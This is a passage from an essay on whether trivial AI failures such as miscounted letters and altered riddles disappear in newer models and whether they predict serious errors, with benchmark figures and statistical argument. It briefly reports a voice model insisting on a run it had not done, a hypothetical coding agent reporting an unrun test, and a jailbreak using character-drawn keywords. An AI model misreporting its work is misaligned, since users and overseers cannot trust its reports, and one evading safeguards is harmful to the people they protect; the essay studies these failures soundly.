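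Their claim about machines is too strong, however. They support it with examples rather than measurements, and later research suggests that models' errors do cluster. On the paired questions, commercial models made far more mistakes on questions where an object had to be at the destination than on other types. Mistakes about letters cluster too. Such errors seem random to users who don't know what causes them. That is still a practical problem, because people have a lifetime of experience with human mistakes and very little with these.

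The difference in doubt between people and models is also smaller than it seems. In Wunderlich's records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but it set this decisive fact aside and recommended walking. Hunt similarly noticed that his password manager hadn't responded, but found an innocent explanation. However, Hunt realised his mistake on his own within moments, and Kramnik clutched his forehead as soon as he saw the mating move on the board. OpenAI's voice model, by contrast, kept insisting on a ten-minute run after several objections. Other models do better once someone raises the problem, so this difference depends on the system.

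Human institutions have developed safeguards around people's particular weaknesses, and AI systems mostly lack equivalents. Schneier and Sanders mention casinos, which rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards. These safeguards work because someone knew which mistakes to expect. Rotating shifts doesn't help with a model that doesn't get tired, and a reviewer who looks for plausible human errors may not think to check that a plan for washing a car gets the car to the car wash.

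Many of the human cases also depend on divided attention or misplaced trust, and the ability returns once that condition is removed. The radiologists would have seen the gorilla if someone had told them to look for anything unusual, and Phillips's staff stopped seeing psychic effects once they stopped trusting the volunteers. A model that answers the car wash question has no other task, no jet lag and nobody deceiving it, so any excuse for its mistake has to rest on a different condition.

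### One weakness in every copy

A second opinion is useful because people differ in training, mood and experience. A second copy of a language model is much less useful, because it has the same parameters and therefore the same weaknesses. Different models can also share a weakness. In Wunderlich's test, 33 of the 53 models recommended walking in all ten attempts, perhaps because they had learned from similar text.

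An attacker can also keep trying to fool a chatbot without making it harder to fool, because it usually begins each conversation with no memory of earlier attempts. Shaw and Edwards practised on researchers by failing on purpose at their first attempt, then watching the laboratory's videotapes to see what the camera had caught. But rumours about them reached the staff, who tightened the controls, and the two could not start again with identical researchers who had heard nothing. Someone attacking a chatbot can try thousands of variations in a night and keep the ones that work.

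Schneier and Sanders point out that some methods of getting a model to break its rules are familiar from ordinary fraud, such as pretending to be someone else or claiming that the request is a joke. Others would never work on a person. For example, one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the key words as patterns of typed characters. A company that knows only about human fraud will therefore miss some of the tricks it has to guard against.

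### Retraining, checking and asking again

The defenders can reply that the same features make machines easier to repair. Only Hunt and the people who read his account learned from his experience, but a company that fixes a model can fix every copy at once. It can also test a model thousands of times before release, which no human expert would tolerate. Retraining has a mixed record, however. Phillips's controls stopped tricks that his staff hadn't worked out, whereas KataGo learned to resist the attacks it was trained on and then lost to slightly different ones.

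Schneier and Sanders suggest another method that people wouldn't tolerate, which is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combine the answers. How much this helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If each answer is right with probability p, and the answers are independent, the chance that most of eleven answers are right is

Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11,

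where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of eleven. The table applies this to the car wash question, using success rates from Wunderlich's ten attempts per model and from the survey of people.

| Who answers | One answer is right | Most of eleven answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven different people | 71.5% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 25% |
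| A model that always says "walk" | 0% | 0% |

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, so the models' figures are illustrative. But they show that repeating a question improves the results of a model that is usually right and worsens those of one that is usually wrong. If the mistake depends on the wording, rephrasing the question might help where repeating it doesn't, but most of the open-weight models described earlier favoured walking in every phrasing of the car wash question.

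Asking a model to check its own work has a similar limit. Schneier and Sanders say that this prevents some errors, but that models can also invent plausible-sounding explanations for ridiculous answers. An outside check avoids this problem if it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. For example, one rule made Claudius look up what it had paid before quoting a price, which works for the same reason as counting surgical instruments.

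The deceived experts therefore suggest that a person or a machine can have a real skill and still fall for a simple trick. They don't show that a machine is as reliable as an expert. To show that, we would need to compare how often each fails at the same work, with the usual safeguards in place. Kramnik's case is a single blunder from a long career, and GPT-5's is a three-in-ten error rate on a question that people chose because it fools machines, so the two can't provide that comparison.

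## Whether trivial failures fade, and whether they predict serious ones

People who argue about trivial failures often disagree about two factual questions. The first is whether the failures go away as models improve. If they do, a clip of a failure from this year is weak evidence about next year's systems. The second is whether a model that makes silly mistakes is also more likely to make serious ones, for example when it advises a doctor or changes a company's software. If it isn't, people can't use the clips to work out where to be careful.

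### Marcus and Alexander

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had completed badly. When he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Later that year he and Ernest Davis published a second list for GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. In one example, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" to continue a story in which someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

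For *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reran many of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, it got five to seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it four and a half. It now counted three trophies correctly and no longer said that the juice drinker died. But when a prompt said that someone had left their keys in a pub and gone home, it still put the keys in their purse. Alexander gave the half mark for the prompt about a lawyer with a stained suit, because the model still had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court but now added that this would not normally be appropriate. He also tried a similar example for each prompt to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

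Alexander saw a cycle in this. A company releases a model, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does them, and the critics find slightly less trivial ones. Alexander argued that Marcus's examples don't identify whatever the models lack, since the next model corrects each of them within a year or two. By his own scores, that is true of most of the examples but not all. He did not conclude that Marcus was wrong about intelligence, and pointed out that someone could fix any particular complaint about ELIZA, a primitive chatbot from the 1960s, without making it intelligent.

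In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the systems had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but argued that the examples only illustrated general problems, such as poor reasoning about objects and people. He thought these problems remained because the systems still had no model of the world, so anyone could still find new failures. He also suspected that OpenAI might have trained on the published examples, though outsiders couldn't check this. Alexander's similar examples suggest that such training wouldn't explain the whole improvement.

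Davis raised a better objection, which Marcus quotes. Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't see whether the new one had got worse at others. This kind of retest can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly. It will get about 14 right and 6 wrong. If someone then asks the same model those 6 questions again, it will get about 4 of them right. It would also get about 4 of the other 14 wrong, but the retest leaves those out. Marcus and Davis had made this bias worse by leaving out questions that a related system answered sensibly. When Davis reran the full GPT-3 list, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrections, but also some backsliding, though Marcus gives no figures.

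*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. Chance is a less likely explanation here, because a model with a 70 per cent chance of solving each problem would solve all 15 only about once in 200 tries. But the problems had been public for years by then, so GPT-4 could have learned some of the answers.

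Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected the same. They therefore agreed that new models correct most published failures and that critics soon find others. They disagreed about whether the new failures have the same cause as the old ones, and a bet on whether failures exist could not test that. Marcus mentioned a better measure, the failure rate, when he allowed that there might be "fewer absolute howlers per attempt". A model whose failure rate fell from one prompt in ten to one in a thousand would be a hundred times as reliable, but a persistent critic could still find failures.

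The psychologist Steven Pinker took up the same question in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He granted that each new GPT might avoid its predecessor's blunders, and admitted that large networks had already refuted his intuitions. But he argued that the main purpose of language is to express and perceive intentions, not to extrapolate text, and that this was why no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. People now use language models for both, so the part of his argument that anyone could check no longer holds.

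### Riddles with the trick removed

Researchers can avoid the problem of published answers by changing a famous question so that the famous answer is wrong. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, and a model that still mentions the horse has recognised the riddle but missed the change.

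In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs. They asked each of nine models every question ten times, with reasoning modes off, and had 100 people from a Princeton University participant pool answer six questions each.

| | Genuine riddles | Same riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Averaged over both kinds of question, the models got 67.9 per cent right and the people 65.8 per cent. But they tended to make different mistakes, which these averages don't show. The models treated the question as a trick in 90.8 per cent of their wrong answers to the altered riddles, while people's more common mistake with the genuine ones was to take them literally.

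The researchers also gave the models the first 40 per cent of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The models that could do this for the most riddles also solved the most riddles. But the better a model had memorised a riddle, the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This is good evidence that memory of the original caused many of the mistakes.

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but newer models didn't always have smaller drops. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops, while Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6 also had one of the largest, although it had answered the car wash question correctly ten times out of ten, so a model that avoids one trivial failure can still be prone to another.

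Earlier models also had trouble with altered puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, often because they gave the original puzzle's solution. Prompting models to reason in a more structured way reliably helped but didn't close the gap.

Some collections of altered puzzles can't show how common such failures are. Puzzle writers for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were told to make a famous puzzle trivial, check that large models still gave the old answer, and start again if they didn't. This finds failures efficiently, but newer models will tend to score better on the resulting list even if they are no better overall, for the reason Davis gave.

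### School sums with new numbers

A similar experiment with arithmetic shows how easily researchers can overinterpret a drop in scores. GSM8K is a well-known set of school mathematics problems. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues, some of whom later worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*, took 100 of them and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

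Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and a model may choose the right numbers to multiply but make arithmetic mistakes when they are large. Once the researchers corrected for number size, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models. One model, phi-2, showed no significant drop when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. For two others, the only explanation the researchers found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

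This doesn't prove that the other 12 models coped equally well with both versions. With only 100 original problems, the analysis could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points. So many models doing worse together could still be due to chance, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would appear to get worse. All the retested models are also old and fairly small, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest the versions with added irrelevant clauses. GSM-Symbolic is therefore weak evidence about current models, whichever analysis one prefers.

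### SimpleBench

SimpleBench gives a longer record. It has more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many with a misleading detail, and none requires specialised knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17 per cent, and each model answers every question five times.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | 76.4% |
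| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 81.9% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |

The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark records. Models may since have passed the human score. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), published by a web browser company, lists 86.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra Pro on 8 September, but marks both figures as unverified. SimpleBench's own introduction still has Claude Fable as the best model and people ahead of every model. It may be out of date, because an earlier version mentioned only o1-preview's 41.7 per cent when the table below it already had Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4.

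The human score is too imprecise for a model's narrow lead over it to mean much. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, 225 answers in all. Even if all nine were equally good, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, so scores from 79 to 88 per cent are all compatible with the human one.

The rise from 42 to over 80 per cent is much too large to be noise, but it has more than one possible cause. The questions were meant to be hard for the models of 2024, so later models had an advantage. The project has also published some questions, which companies could have used in training. The scores are closer to a measure of capability than of everyday reliability, because the standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks the most realistic answer, and few people prompt a chatbot that way.

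### ARC-AGI-3

The fastest improvement came on ARC-AGI-3, a test that gives models less opportunity to remember answers. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to the foundation in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

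OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9 per cent for the same model. The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and manages the record of what the model has seen and done. The foundation uses its standard harness for every company's models, so 62.7 per cent is the fair figure for comparison. The 99.9 per cent comes from another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI reports that, with this harness, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

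On the standard harness, models went from almost complete failure to a respectable score in six months on a task that was easy for people. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for verified scores, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. But companies can train on similar games, and the test's fame gives them a reason to. That training would make a model better at unfamiliar games of this kind without necessarily making it better at noticing that a car has to be at a car wash. In the month GPT-6 Astra came out, Husk's ChatGPT still counted three Es in "seventeen" instead of four.

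### Why a wrong answer becomes right

When a model stops making a mistake, its developer may have trained it on that question, improved its general ability, or given it a tool. Testing the model on new questions can show which of these happened, since any of them could produce a right answer to the original question.

| What changed | Published question | New variant | New variant, tool removed |
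|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the question | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Better general ability | Right | Right | Right |
| An added tool | Right | Right | Wrong |

Real cases often have more than one cause. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores must come from the harness, because the model was the same. Its score of 62.7 per cent needs another explanation, which could be better general ability, practice on similar games or both.

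Reasoning modes are hard to place in the table because they need no outside tool, but users and developers can turn them off. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* credits these modes with much of the recent progress on the kind of task Marcus uses as an example, since a model that writes out its reasoning can check its work. A system that can catch its mistakes this way has improved even if the underlying model still makes them, just as people catch many of their own mistakes. Since the improvement depends on the mode, there is good reason to ask which one a product uses.

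Writing out steps doesn't help a model if the steps don't make sense. In 2022 Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that had died yesterday would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. GPT-3 generated an answer in which burying the cow takes a few hours and the birth of a new one takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

The cause of an improvement also affects what users can expect next. A tool should keep working on new cases as long as the product includes it and the model uses it. Training on one question may not improve answers to similar questions, much as the repaired Go programs resisted familiar attacks but lost to new variants.

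### Do silly mistakes go with serious ones?

A silly mistake can predict a serious one if both have the same cause. A model that responds to the familiar pattern in an altered riddle might do the same with a patient who resembles a textbook case except for one detail that rules out the usual treatment, or with a contract that looks standard apart from a clause that reverses its effect. It would get both wrong, and its answers would sound convincing. However, Fascendini and colleagues tested only riddles, and they say it is still an open question whether the result extends to other subjects.

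Failing to count letters correctly is less likely to predict serious mistakes in general. A model that can't read individual letters might make errors when it checks a serial number or the spelling of a drug, but there's no obvious reason it would misread a contract. The voice model's report of a ten-minute run is more troubling, because much the same behaviour could be serious in another setting, such as when a coding agent reports the result of a test it never ran.

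The tests described so far can't confirm these hypotheses about causes. The studies of altered riddles, school sums and car washes did not record how often the same models made serious mistakes in medicine, law or software. Most arguments about viral clips therefore only assume that trivial failures are, or are not, linked to serious ones.

In his reply to Alexander, Marcus argued informally that trivial and serious failures are linked. He put GPT-3's silly answers next to a trial conversation in which someone playing a patient asked whether they should kill themselves, and GPT-3 said that they should. But GPT-3 was weak at many things, so its making both kinds of mistake doesn't show that one predicts the other. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, had one of the largest drops on the altered riddles but was the second-best model when AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on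 a simulated company. That is also only one model, and the two tests used different settings.

The obvious next step would be to compare many models and see whether those that make more silly mistakes also make more serious ones. They almost certainly would, because newer models do better at nearly everything, and this alone would produce a correlation. To learn whether silly mistakes add any information, researchers have to allow for general ability. If x is the rate of silly mistakes, y the rate of serious ones and z general ability, the correlation between x and y that remains is

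(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and so on. Suppose both kinds of mistake have a correlation of −0.8 with general ability. They will then have a correlation of 0.64 with each other even if there is no further connection between them, since 0.64 − (−0.8)(−0.8) = 0. Someone who plotted silly mistakes against serious ones would see an impressive trend and learn nothing from it about the clips. Small numbers of models make this harder still. With nine, as in the riddle study, even an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

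Studying one model at a time avoids the problem of general ability. Researchers could collect real cases that closely resemble a well-known case but need a different answer, and compare the model's errors on them with its errors on similarly difficult cases that don't resemble a well-known one. Because serious errors are rare, a study would need about 750 cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3 to 6 per cent. Experts would have to judge every answer.

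### Better tests

A good test of whether trivial failures fade would use questions written before a model's release and kept secret. The testers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file, which would let them prove later that nobody had changed the questions, without revealing them in advance. They should keep questions that current models answer correctly, so they can detect whether later models get worse. Marcus and Davis set a good example in one respect by publishing all of the roughly 150 prompts they tried on GPT-3, including those it answered successfully.

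Each question should be paired with a slightly changed version that has the opposite answer, as in the riddle study and the paired questions about couches and lamps. Running the pairs with and without tools, and with and without reasoning modes, would show which of the two an improvement depends on.

Every model should answer each question several times, and people should answer under the same conditions. Nine people are too few, because estimating a human score of about 84 per cent to within 2 percentage points would require roughly 1,300 answers, or 52 people answering 25 questions each. Researchers would need more if people differ a lot in ability.

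It also helps to fix the marking rules in advance. Fascendini and colleagues registered a plan to accept only one answer to each riddle, but then found that some other answers made sense. Accepting those raised people's score on the genuine riddles from 36.7 to 50.5 per cent. They reported both sets of results, so readers can see that people and models still failed in opposite directions under the original plan.

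Researchers could test the more important claim, that trivial failures predict serious ones, by making predictions about real use. Before a hospital or software company starts using two new models, one group could predict from the models' trivial failures which model will make serious errors more often, and in what kinds of case. Another group could make the same predictions from ordinary benchmark scores. After some months, reviewers who hadn't seen the predictions would count the serious errors. If the first group did better across many such trials, trivial failures would be a useful warning. Otherwise, people would need other evidence about risk.

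### Hassabis's standard

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed judging whether a system is artificial general intelligence by how long it takes people to find an obvious flaw in it, rather than by a fixed list of questions. In a May 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that anyone could find such a flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a school mathematics problem it couldn't solve. Finding one in an artificial general intelligence, he thought, should take "maybe a team of experts" a couple of months. Firstpost reports that he later said Google's own Gemini models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still made simple mistakes in high school mathematics.

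The standard has an advantage over benchmarks because a company can train a model on every known trick question but not on those nobody has thought of yet. It also measures how hard failures are to find, which is what changes if Marcus and Alexander are both right that old failures disappear and new ones turn up. Husk found a wrong answer in OpenAI's new voice model within about a day, so that model was far from passing.

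As Hassabis stated it, though, the standard is too vague to use as a test, because how long a search takes depends on how many people are searching. Suppose a system fails one easy question in 60,000. Five experts who each try 200 random easy questions a day would take about two months, on average, to find a failure, so the system would roughly meet the standard. But if a million people each ask it one easy question a day, they will find about 17 failures a day.

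Time without a discovered failure also means little unless someone is looking for one. For example, KataGo's weakness went undiscovered for three years. A proper version of the standard would have to count attempts by skilled people to break the system rather than months.

The word "obvious" needs a definition too. Hassabis takes the human brain as his reference point, since it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. Yet people, including doctors, judged an operation differently when researchers worded the same odds another way, and if that counts as an obvious hole, people fail the standard. An obvious hole could instead mean a wrong answer to a question that nearly every adult gets right. This definition is the useful one for finding where machines fall short of people, but people as a group cannot fail it, because the questions they get wrong don't count.

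Researchers could repeat the search for easy failures on each new model, using the same team and number of attempts and publishing every question they ask. This would show whether easy failures are becoming rarer, which retesting models on old mistakes can't show. Passing would be evidence only about a model's consistency, not about how much harm it could do.
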